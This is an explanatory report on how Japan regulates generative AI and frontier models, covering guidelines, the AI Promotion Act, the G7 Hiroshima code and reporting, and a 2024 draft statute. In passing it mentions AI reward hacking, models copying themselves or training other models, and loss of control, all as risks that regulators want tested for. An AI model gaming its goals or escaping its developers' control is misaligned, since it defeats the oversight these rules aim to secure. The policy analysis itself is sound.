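# How Japan regulates generative AI and models that could cause extreme harm

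## Who makes AI rules in Japan, and with what instruments

Japan governs artificial intelligence through voluntary guidelines, older laws such as those on copyright and personal data, and, since 2025, the AI Promotion Act, which sets out duties and state powers but no penalties. On 27 November 2026, a government expert panel outlined an amendment that would require providers of advanced AI services to take safety measures and would add penalties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Much of the earlier debate was about how effective advice would be and when the state would need the power to give orders.

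### Some terms

Japan's economy and communications ministries define generative AI as a collective term for AI built on models that can produce text, images, computer programs and similar output. *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), an interim report published in February 2025 by a government council and its study group, repeats that definition and contrasts such general-purpose systems with AI made for one task, such as recognising speech or steering a car.

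A foundation model is a large model that is trained on very broad data and can be adapted for many different services. The AI White Paper (*AI ホワイトペーパー*, 2023), drafted by a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), gives large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as the typical case. The company that trains the model, the company that builds a service on it and the customer may be separate parties, so whoever writes a rule has to decide which of them it binds.

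A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, so legislators who want to single out frontier models need a test that officials can apply. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers of certain models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Japanese study group had doubts about using training compute because developers had begun to build highly capable models that did not depend on scale.

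### From principles to penalties

Soft law means guidelines and codes that the state issues but cannot enforce by penalty, while hard law means statutory duties backed by orders or penalties. The interim report compares the two. Hard law lets a public body compel compliance, but it takes time to draft, since a restriction on people's rights has to be clear, and it may hold back the field it covers. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology does, but they rely on companies' goodwill. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 concluded that the state should legislate only where it cannot expect companies to deal with a problem themselves. One of their reasons was specific to Japan, where they thought companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might deter them even from research it does not forbid.

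From weakest to strongest, the instruments are:

| Instrument | Example | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Human-centric AI principles | No legal consequence |
| Ministerial guidelines | AI Guidelines for Business | No penalty, though courts and customers may take note |
| Comply-or-explain code | Draft code on generative AI and intellectual property | Public criticism if it neither complies nor gives a reason |
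| Basic law | AI Promotion Act | Breach of a duty that carries no sanction |
| Administrative guidance | Advice to a firm under the AI Promotion Act | Bad publicity, perhaps official naming |
| Recommendation | Data protection law; proposed for AI | An order |
| Order | Data protection law; proposed for AI | A penalty |
| Penalty | Proposed for AI | The fine itself, whose size the AI proposal leaves open |

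The two ministries' guidelines are not binding and carry no penalties, as The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) points out, though some of their wording sounds like law. Under a revision drafted in February 2026, for example, AI operators would have to obtain customers' consent when an AI-based system sells them something expensive. In *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI*, two practitioners, Inoue and Kamata (2025), argue that the guidelines may still influence how courts read the law, what the government buys and how investors rate a company. This is plausible, but they give no case in which it has happened. Basing a guideline on a statute does not change much by itself either. Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to produce a guideline, but the Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary of the draft, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*,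 describes its purpose as encouraging voluntary effort.

Under a comply-or-explain code, a method taken from corporate governance, a firm either follows the code or states publicly why it does not. When the government drafted such a code for generative AI and intellectual property, the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, objected in *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026) that nobody could tell what counted as an adequate explanation. It asked for collections of good examples and for the government to say which article of the AI Promotion Act the code rested on. The lack of a standard for explanations leaves conscientious firms unsure when they have done enough and lets careless ones get by with a thin excuse.

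A basic law (*kihonhō*) sets out principles and policy direction and leaves detailed rules to other laws. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, classifies the 2025 Act as a basic law and interprets its one direct demand on businesses as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary, in its *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), says simply that businesses must cooperate. The difference has little practical effect while the Act has no penalty for refusing, although the interim report argued that writing a duty into law has some disciplining effect by itself.

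Administrative guidance is a request, piece of advice or warning that officials give to a particular firm, which has no legal duty to follow it. Its force comes from the firm's wish to protect its reputation and stay on good terms with the authorities. In June 2023 the data protection regulator gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a warning of this kind. Inoue and Kamata say such warnings, though non-binding, set a baseline for compliance. FPF, relying on Japanese press reports, says the government could probably publish the names of firms in serious cases under the 2025 Act.

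It is less clear how well this works on a company that has little need for the Japanese government's goodwill. Foreign companies supply most of the generative AI that people use in Japan, and securing their cooperation was already a concern in the interim report. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) that some businesses did not cooperate with state investigations under the Act, according to the amendment working group's outline of 18 November 2026. The outline does not name the businesses or the investigations, so it is unclear whether being based abroad was the reason.

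The next steps up are the recommendation (*kankoku*), a formal statement of what a firm should correct, and the order (*meirei*), which legally requires the firm to correct it. Under the draft amendment, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), the state would first recommend a correction, then order it if the firm ignored the recommendation without good reason, and would penalise only disobedience to that order or to a demand for reports.

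Japanese officials call this an indirect penalty. Under a direct penalty, a hotel would commit an offence by not having working fire alarms, while under an indirect one it would do so only if it failed to follow an inspector's order to install them. The working group rejected direct penalties for anything a company does or fails to do in AI research and use. Indirect penalties give firms that make honest mistakes a chance to correct them, but the authorities must first learn of the problem, so the power to demand reports matters as much as the power to give orders.

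### Who holds which instrument

The Cabinet Office does most of the drafting. Its secretariat prepared the AI Promotion Act and serves the AI Strategy Headquarters, which is headed by the prime minister and includes all the other ministers. It also serves the AI Strategy Expert Panel, whose working group drew up the draft amendment. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel in December 2025. The minutes, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), list professors and lawyers alongside executives from Sony, NEC and Sakana AI, a Japanese AI developer. Sakana AI was later one of six companies that gave the working group their views on the amendment.

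The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) writes the AI Guidelines for Business jointly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). Two other bodies apply older laws to AI. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the data protection law, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs oversees copyright. In March 2024, a subcommittee of the agency's advisory council set out its interpretation of how existing copyright law applies to AI, though courts can disagree with it. The ministries that already regulate medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services remain responsible for them.

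The Digital Agency, which leads on the government's own computer systems, has a smaller part. Since 24 November 2026 it has hosted an expert panel on who should pay when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, buys something its user never wanted. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* gives June 2027 as the earliest date for the panel's report. The panel's work is separate from the amendment. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), founded in 2024, evaluates AI safety but does not regulate anyone. It had roughly 30 staff at the end of 2025, when the government planned to double that number.

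LDP policy groups have no legal powers, but they often propose AI rules before the government does. In February 2024, five volunteers from one of these groups considered whether Japan needed a statute for frontier models in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024). Three of the five, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, also sat on the government council or study group behind the interim report, and Okada and Ikegai were on the expert panel in December 2025. Ideas can therefore pass from the party to the government through the same few people. The party has continued to make proposals, and 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in May 2026, has a section on shifting the focus from the strictness of regulation to the design of trust.

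### The route of a bill

On paper, a government bill goes through a series of steps in order. An expert panel reports, and the responsible office invites public comment. The ruling party's policy committees review the draft, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's own legal office, checks every clause. The cabinet then adopts the bill and sends it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

In practice the stages overlap, as they did for the AI Promotion Act. The study group first met on 2 August 2024 and took up its draft report on 26 December, but by November the Cabinet Office had already written a briefing on the bill for the Bureau, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024). The names of the strategy and its headquarters were still blank, but the outline already had general provisions, basic measures, a strategy, a headquarters and supplementary provisions, with no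 chapter on penalties.

Officials had probably settled on the bill's basic shape before the public saw either the bill or the report, though comments could still change the report and the bill's details. Public comment on the report ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. By 20 January, the Cabinet Office was already answering queries on the bill's wording, apparently from the Bureau. One query, recorded in 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), was why the text used several different Japanese connecting phrases for the promotion of AI. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) counts 4,557 public comments, with 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The final report came out on 4 February, and the Diet passed the Act on 28 May.

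The four-week consultation was longer than a later one on the revised AI Basic Plan, the cabinet's statutory plan for AI policy. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the later consultation lasted less than a week. It acknowledged that the government did not have to consult on the plan, but asked for about a month.

By custom, the LDP reviews a text before the cabinet decides on it, while the text is still easy to change. Officials took the first AI Basic Plan to the party's digital headquarters on 10 December 2025, with cabinet approval due later that month (The Japan News, *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety*, 2025).

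The timing of new laws then depends on the Diet's calendar. The ordinary session opens in January and lasts 150 days, so it normally ends in June unless the Diet extends it. Governments submit most of their bills in this session, and a bill that misses it has to wait for an extraordinary session, usually in the autumn, or for the following January. In January 2026, for instance, the government was preparing a data protection bill for the session due to open on the 23rd, according to The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations* (2026). A law may take effect some time after it passes. The AI Promotion Act took effect in part on 4 June 2025 and in full on 1 September, according to 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

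Infobae reports a plan to consult the public on the draft amendment and then submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary session. That date is third-hand, from a website that cites the business daily Nikkei, and the working group's outline of 18 November includes no date.

As of December 2026, Japan's AI Promotion Act is in force but carries no penalties. Voluntary guidelines and the general laws on copyright, personal data and crime also apply. The panel's outline proposes binding safety duties, orders and indirect penalties for high-performance AI, meaning AI able to play a central part in causing grave harm to society, but it has not yet become a bill.

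## 2016 to 2023: voluntary principles, the arrival of ChatGPT and the Hiroshima Process

Japan started writing AI principles in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and its government seemed at first to want more than voluntary guidance. Japan chaired the G7, a group of large rich democracies, that year and planned to present eight principles for AI research to the group's technology ministers in Takamatsu in April (The Japan Times, 2016). The government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply", according to *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (The Nation (Thailand), 2016). The minister due to present the principles was Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in 2025.

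A paper from her own ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, was milder. *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* called for talks on an international guideline modeled on the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that drafts policy standards.

### Nine principles for developers

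The ministry then convened a group of outside experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* in 2017. The list had grown to nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The experts described the text as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law".

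They thought it too early to aim for regulation because AI was still developing. They also thought shared guidelines would be more useful than national ones because online services cross borders. They wanted to protect academic freedom and to avoid burdening developers or favouring one technique over another. A business group, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), took a similar view. In a comment of 31 January, while the ministry was still drafting, it argued that innovation in AI needs a free and open environment. The conference included executives from Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google, and academics such as Yutaka Matsuo.

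To keep AI systems controllable, the draft asked developers to try to test in advance for reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal but not what its developer intended. It also asked them to consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could shut the system down or disconnect it from the network. But the draft covered AI only at the stage when it was connected to a network, and excluded work in laboratories and secure test environments. Even these voluntary guidelines would therefore not have covered a company that built a dangerous model and kept it in-house.

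The G7 did not adopt the draft. When its ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they mentioned the Japanese conference as one example of useful debate and recognised a need for more discussion, according to slides by Tsuchiya (2018).

At home, the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The seven principles cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness together with accountability and transparency. They address society as a whole, including the state. They are much more general than the 2017 draft and contain nothing comparable to its advice on reward hacking. The LDP's 2023 White Paper says that from 2019 the government relied mainly on guidelines and did not consider binding law for AI in general. The Diet had changed copyright law with AI training in mind in 2018, but that change was an exception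 that loosened restrictions.

### Agile governance

The economy ministry, METI, set out the theory behind this approach, "agile governance", in its *Governance Innovation* reports between 2020 and 2022. It applied the theory to AI in guidelines of July 2021, which it revised in January 2022. *AI Governance in Japan*, a report by METI's experts also from July 2021, concluded that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being.

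Agile governance works as two loops, one inside the other. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications:

1. The state consults companies and the public and sets a goal, for example that lending decisions should not discriminate unfairly. It does not prescribe a method.
2. The bank analyses the risks of its own system and chooses the means, such as different training data or a human check on refusals.
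3. It runs the system, monitors the results and explains to outsiders what it is doing.
4. If the results fall short of the goal, the bank changes its methods and goes round again. This is the inner loop.
5. From time to time, the state and the companies ask whether the goal and the rules still make sense, given new technology and what they have learned, and revise them. This is the outer loop.

METI made the usual argument that guidelines can keep up with the technology. It also argued that an AI system's behaviour can change as its data change, and that the company running the system usually knows more about it than any official does. Relying on guidelines was reasonable for the AI that most Japanese companies used in 2021, such as tools for inspecting products or forecasting demand, because mistakes were mostly small and a company could correct them.

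Like other soft law, agile governance depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. A company has to look for its own failures, report them honestly and spend money on fixing them, even when the people harmed are not its customers and its competitors do none of this. METI's reports discussed lighter sanctions as an incentive for companies to cooperate with investigators, but its AI guidelines had no sanctions. Agile governance also relies on learning from results, which is a poor way to manage extreme risks because the first bad result may be catastrophic.

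### The White Paper and the AI Strategy Council

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The LDP set up a project team under Masaaki Taira, a member of the Diet, on 3 February 2023. The team had a draft of the White Paper by 30 March, and it was published in April. The White Paper argued that foundation models were changing the conditions on which Japan's soft-law policy rested. The leading models came mainly from American and European companies and their products crossed borders, so rules very different from those abroad could isolate the Japanese market. The team expected the risks of a separate Japanese approach to outweigh the benefits at some point.

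It sorted the dangers for which other countries were considering legislation into three groups:

- **Human rights, health and safety:** the use of AI for crime, for state surveillance or to exploit children and disabled people.
- **National security:** military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology, and disinformation.
- **Democracy:** foreign interference in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

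The team recommended that the government study concrete measures in these areas, including legal regulation. This was a change from 2019, although the team only recommended study, and the document was mostly about promoting AI. The team's list did not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI escaping its developer's control. The draft noted that models improve dramatically once their training compute reaches between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The team concluded from this that Japan needed more computers, but did not suggest that the government monitor those who had them.

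In May 2023 the government created the AI Strategy Council, chaired by Matsuo. Later that month the council published a provisional list of seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal information, more sophisticated crime, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks, misuse in education, copyright infringement and unemployment. It advised the government to apply existing laws and guidelines first and to consider further measures where these fell short. Only cyberattacks clearly overlapped with what would later count as extreme risk. Most of the others were problems that ChatGPT's users and critics were already discussing, and in June the data protection regulator warned OpenAI about one of them.

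### What the Hiroshima Process asks of developers

Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023, and the leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their May summit. On 30 October they published its two main texts, a set of 11 guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a code of conduct. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that President Biden signed his executive order on AI the same day. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* describes the principles as voluntary and as a companion to the code. The code's actions have nearly the same headings as the principles but add detail.

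In G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the 11 actions are, in short:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and before release, using both internal and independent external tests.
2. After release, look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, for instance by rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
3. Publish reports on each significant new system, covering its capabilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
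4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), servers and data from theft, including by insiders.
7. Help users to recognise AI-made content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
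8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop and use international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's first action covers extreme risks. Developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people who do not work for a state. They should also consider whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though the code says such capabilities may be worth keeping for defence. The only loss-of-control risk listed is that models could copy themselves or train other models. The code also mentions AI that can interfere with critical infrastructure, and events that set off a chain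 reaction affecting a whole city.

This covers much more than the White Paper or the AI Strategy Council's list did, and Japan endorsed it only months later. The code is weak on what developers should do after testing a model. They should reduce the risks they find and consider whether the model is fit to leave development, but the code sets no capability threshold and no level of risk at which work must stop, and nobody rules on breaches. Its firmest passage says that developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. The G7 calls the whole code voluntary guidance, meant for use while governments work out more lasting rules.

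None of these texts legally bound the developer of a dangerous model. In 2023, a company in Japan that found its model could help someone make a nerve agent had no AI-specific legal duty to run further tests, inform the government or hold back the release. General laws on crime and negligence applied, but they mostly deal with harm after it has happened.

On 1 December 2023, the G7's digital ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, a wider package that included the code. A version of the guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, added a twelfth principle on responsible use. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework a promising signal of international alignment. Hiroki Habuka had worked on agile governance at METI, and the code follows a similar pattern, in which governments agree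 on the aims and each developer decides how to meet them.

### Who reports, and what the reports show

The code included a promise to develop ways of monitoring its use. The G7 committed itself to this in a declaration at Trento in March 2024 and then asked the OECD to design a mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot that summer, the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers under their names. It does not check the answers first, and taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code.

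Nineteen organisations had reports online in April 2025, and 25 did by the end of the year. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called this a modest result for a G7-backed project. In May 2026, the OECD released a simpler reporting form with more tick-box answers, partly to attract smaller companies. It published 31 reports using the new form on 2 October and another four by 19 November, bringing the 2026 total to 35 so far.

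French organisations accounted for almost all of the growth. They filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year France chaired the G7, while Japanese reports fell from nine to eight and American reports stayed at seven. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) had reported in May that 56 French organisations had joined, so most of them must have pledged to report but not yet done so.

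The total is also a poor guide to how many developers of frontier models take part. The G7 wrote the code of conduct for the most advanced systems, but the organisations that filed in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both 2025 and 2026. No company based in China has filed, and neither have the French developer Mistral or Japan's Sakana AI. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two Japanese companies that build their own models, filed in 2025 but had not filed again by 19 November 2026.

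The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers 20 of the first reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations used red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but few had put watermarks or similar tools into practice. The reports were sometimes hard to compare because frontier developers and small firms adapting someone else's model answered the same questions. Participants strongly opposed any ranking because they thought it could penalise honesty. That concern is reasonable, but without rankings or checks, customers and regulators have little means of telling whether a developer is careful or has just written a good report.

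The new version has a more structured questionnaire, with questions about AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that had responded by October build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight said that they assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The other 18 may do more than they wrote down, but if they don't, this is a serious gap, because much of the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access.

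By late 2026 the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process's aims, had 69 countries and the European Union as members, and a separate partners' community had 52 companies and organisations, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier models. The French chair's statement refers to misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also refers to unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, which is broader than the code's clause on self-copying.

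The ministers discussed what developers could do before and after release, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It lists the reporting framework among the existing work that governments could use, in voluntary cooperation with developers. 春夏冬 considers this a gain for Japan because cooperation will build on a process Japan started rather than on a new institution. The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious incidents involving frontier models, but they did not decide to set one up.

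## February to May 2024: the first proposal to regulate frontier models by statute

In February 2024, the five volunteers from an LDP working group proposed that Japan regulate the developers of frontier models by law, with fines and criminal penalties. The five were Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and the lawyers Maruta and Koyano. On 16 February they presented their draft, 19 slides, to the party project team that had written the 2023 White Paper. The proposed law's working title was the Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI. The proposal never became a bill, and in 2025 the government chose a law without penalties instead.

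### Why the volunteers wanted a statute

Tonomura, Okada and colleagues divided the AI business into developers, service providers and users. Existing laws prohibited some conduct, and sector laws applied to some providers and users, for example in medicine and transport. The volunteers aimed their main duties only at companies that develop frontier models. A hospital or bank that only used such a model would have had no new duties.

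The volunteers first argued that Japan's approach to AI regulation was diverging from those of the EU, the United States and China. The EU's institutions had agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023, with extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The volunteers acknowledged that President Biden's executive order bound only federal agencies. But on 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report deals to train powerful models with both civilian and military uses, with criminal penalties for violations. China had required safety assessments for some generative AI services since August 2023.

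This argument was solid on Europe but weaker on the United States, where it rested on a proposed rule about cloud computing, voluntary pledges by 15 companies and an executive order that President Trump later revoked.

The volunteers made a more durable argument about information, using two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process offers a service in Japan built on its own frontier model. Japanese officials cannot assess the risk because they know nothing about how the company trained the model or how it protects it. In the second, a large American developer voluntarily shares some information with Japan in normal times. When something goes wrong, the developer deals first with the American and European authorities, because they have legal powers over it. Japanese officials learn less, and later, while the harm spreads. This argument largely survives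 the American change of course, because a developer would still deal with Japan later if even one other government had such powers.

### Which developers the law would cover

The state would designate companies as "specified AI foundation model developers", based on the scale and purpose of their models. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the drafters did not mean to include small models or start-ups.

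However, they set no threshold. The possible measures they suggested were the number of parameters (weights) in a model, the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. They did not mention training compute, although the EU and the US both used it. The difference is small in practice, because parameters and data together largely determine compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data.

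The volunteers also left open how developers would be designated. If the state designated them on its own initiative, officials might need powers to investigate who qualified. If developers had to report themselves, the law might need a penalty for those who didn't. Nor did the volunteers settle whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan. That limit would have exempted a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house, as the voluntary guidelines drafted in 2017 would have done.

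### The seven duties

A designated developer would have had to set up systems for seven tasks. Tonomura and colleagues took these tasks from the pledges that leading AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. An eighth pledge, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, would have been hard to enforce, and they left it out.

| Duty in the Japanese draft | Further detail in the matching American pledge |
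|---|---|
| Test AI for safety in particularly high-risk areas, in-house and with outsiders | Misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biology and cyber |
| Share information about risks with other companies and the government | Dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights | Protection against insiders as well as outside attackers |
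| Promote the discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Incentives for people who look for them |
| Adopt a way of notifying users that generative AI is in use | Watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images |
| Publish the AI's capabilities and limits | Suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on fairness and bias |
| Promote research on AI's risks to society | Priority for work on bias, discrimination and privacy |

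Most of these tasks also appear in the Hiroshima code of conduct, but the draft would have made them legal duties. The duties on testing, sharing information and protecting weights are the most directly relevant to extreme risks. None of the seven duties explicitly covered a model acting outside its developer's control, though the Hiroshima code had touched on that danger.

The statute would have set out the duties in general terms, and companies or industry associations would have written the detailed standards, an arrangement known as co-regulation. For example, the private sector would have decided the scale and frequency of red-team tests and the level of cybersecurity, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute. The volunteers pointed to the EU, where standards bodies fill in the general requirements of the AI Act. They had not decided whether Japan should also leave this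 to standards bodies, have interested parties negotiate a code, or set up a private certification scheme.

Co-regulation makes sense for a technology that changes faster than statutes do, but the companies with the most to lose from strict standards would have had a large part in writing them. The draft also set no minimum amount of testing.

The proposal also had no explicit rule against releasing a dangerous model. The Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute notes that the drafters did not envisage immediate bans or restrictions on particular models because of their content. Unless an industry standard required it to wait, a developer could have found a serious danger in testing and released the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the seven duties.

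### Reports, inspections and penalties

Each designated developer would have had to report regularly on its compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as J-AISI, which opened the same month. Tonomura and colleagues left open whether the developer would also have to publish the report. The state would have reviewed the report, consulting interested parties if it chose, and published its assessment. In some cases it could have asked the developer to correct a failing. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could have demanded more information and inspected the developer's premises.

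The proposal backed this with administrative fines and criminal penalties, but left the amounts undecided. The slides are inconsistent about what would trigger them. One slide lists breaches of orders and of the duty to report, while the one-page outline at the end lists breaches of orders and of duties in general.

Under the narrower wording, a developer that did no safety tests could have avoided a penalty by reporting this honestly and then obeying any order to start testing. That is close to the indirect penalty in the 2026 draft amendment. Under the wider wording, the failure to test could itself have been punishable. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute follows the narrower version. The discrepancy may just be loose wording on a slide. The section on supervision has a similar gap, as it lets the state "ask" for a correction but does not spell out a power to issue the orders that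 the penalties were meant to enforce.

### How the draft would have applied to a foreign model

Suppose a company in a country outside the Hiroshima Process trains a general-purpose model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It has no office in Japan, keeps the weights secret, and sells a Japanese-language chatbot through its website. By the rule of thumb above, training took 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³), or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the 2 × 10²⁵ that Japanese officials quoted for GPT-4 in May 2024.

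The state would probably have had grounds to designate this company. Its model is general-purpose and large for its time, and people in Japan use a service built on it, so it would have fallen within even the narrower geographical scope. But this is uncertain without a threshold. The model would have exceeded a threshold set at the EU's level of 10²⁵ operations, but not one set at the American level of 10²⁶.

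Officials would also have needed to know the model's size, which the company has not published. If the law had relied on developers to come forward and this one had not, officials would have been trying to assess a model they knew nothing about, as in the volunteers' scenario.

Once designated, the company would have had to fulfil all seven duties and report regularly. If its outside testers had found that the model gave an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, the company would have had to share this finding with the government and publicly describe the model's capabilities and limits, though presumably not in detail. The draft did not clearly require it to fix the problem before selling the chatbot. Officials could have asked for a correction only "in certain cases", which the draft did not define.

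Japanese regulators would have had few options if the company had ignored them. They could not have inspected offices abroad without the other country's consent, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in Japan. The draft gave them no power to block the service or to stop Japanese businesses from buying it. The draft would have worked much better on a large American developer with Japanese customers and a local subsidiary than on the unknown company the volunteers were worried about.

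The duty to protect weights covered only unpublished ones, so it would have ended if the company had published its weights. The other duties would have remained, but safeguards are of limited use once anyone can download a model and alter it.

### The timetable and the AI White Paper 2024

The volunteers listed the law's starting date as something to consider later. But Sugiyama and Komiya reported for Reuters, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, that the LDP would propose that the government introduce a law on generative AI within the year. According to the Nikkei article they cite, the party's project team would draft rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI, to deal with problems such as disinformation and rights infringement.

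The newspaper reported a party's plan to make a request of the government, and the plan did not commit any ministry to a bill. The reported aims also differ somewhat from the draft, which gave more space to testing and security than to disinformation. Japan Up Close (2024) links the change of mood partly to complaints in Japan that the law let technology companies infringe copyright on a large scale, but none of the seven duties dealt with copyright.

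The project team continued its hearings, and on 7 March it discussed government policy on advanced AI with Matsuo and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher known for his warnings about extreme risks. The LDP's AI White Paper 2024 followed that spring, shortly before the ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business. In the white paper, the team reported experts' warnings that people could one day lose control of AI, with destructive results. It had not reported such warnings in 2023.

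The team kept a reduced version of the volunteers' idea. It wanted Japanese policy to be based on voluntary action under the guidelines, but recommended that the government create the "necessary minimum" legal framework for AI models that posed extremely large risks, drawing on the thinking behind the draft. It also asked the government to clarify which models the law would cover and what duties it would impose, in light of the Hiroshima Process and developments abroad. It recommended reviewing the existing sector laws for fields such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

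An annex contained the one-page outline of the draft, including its wider wording on penalties. The recommendations did not mention penalties, inspections or a deadline for the law. The party had endorsed some hard law on the riskiest models without committing to the volunteers' version. "Necessary minimum" could mean anything from a duty to report to the whole list of seven.

In early May, The Japan News' *Japan mulls regulating major AI developers amid growing concern over generative AI* (2024) reported that the government had begun to consider rules for major Japanese and foreign developers, possibly based on the LDP proposals. Some people in the government objected that strict regulation would hold back innovation, so the government planned to build a consensus cautiously.

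### The government's concept paper of May 2024

Later that month the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries, set out the government's thinking in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, 2024). The officials had been studying the subject since November 2023, after critics suggested that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that regulation might even be needed for healthy competition. They accepted that Japan had none of the binding laws on large or high-risk AI that were then emerging in Europe and America.

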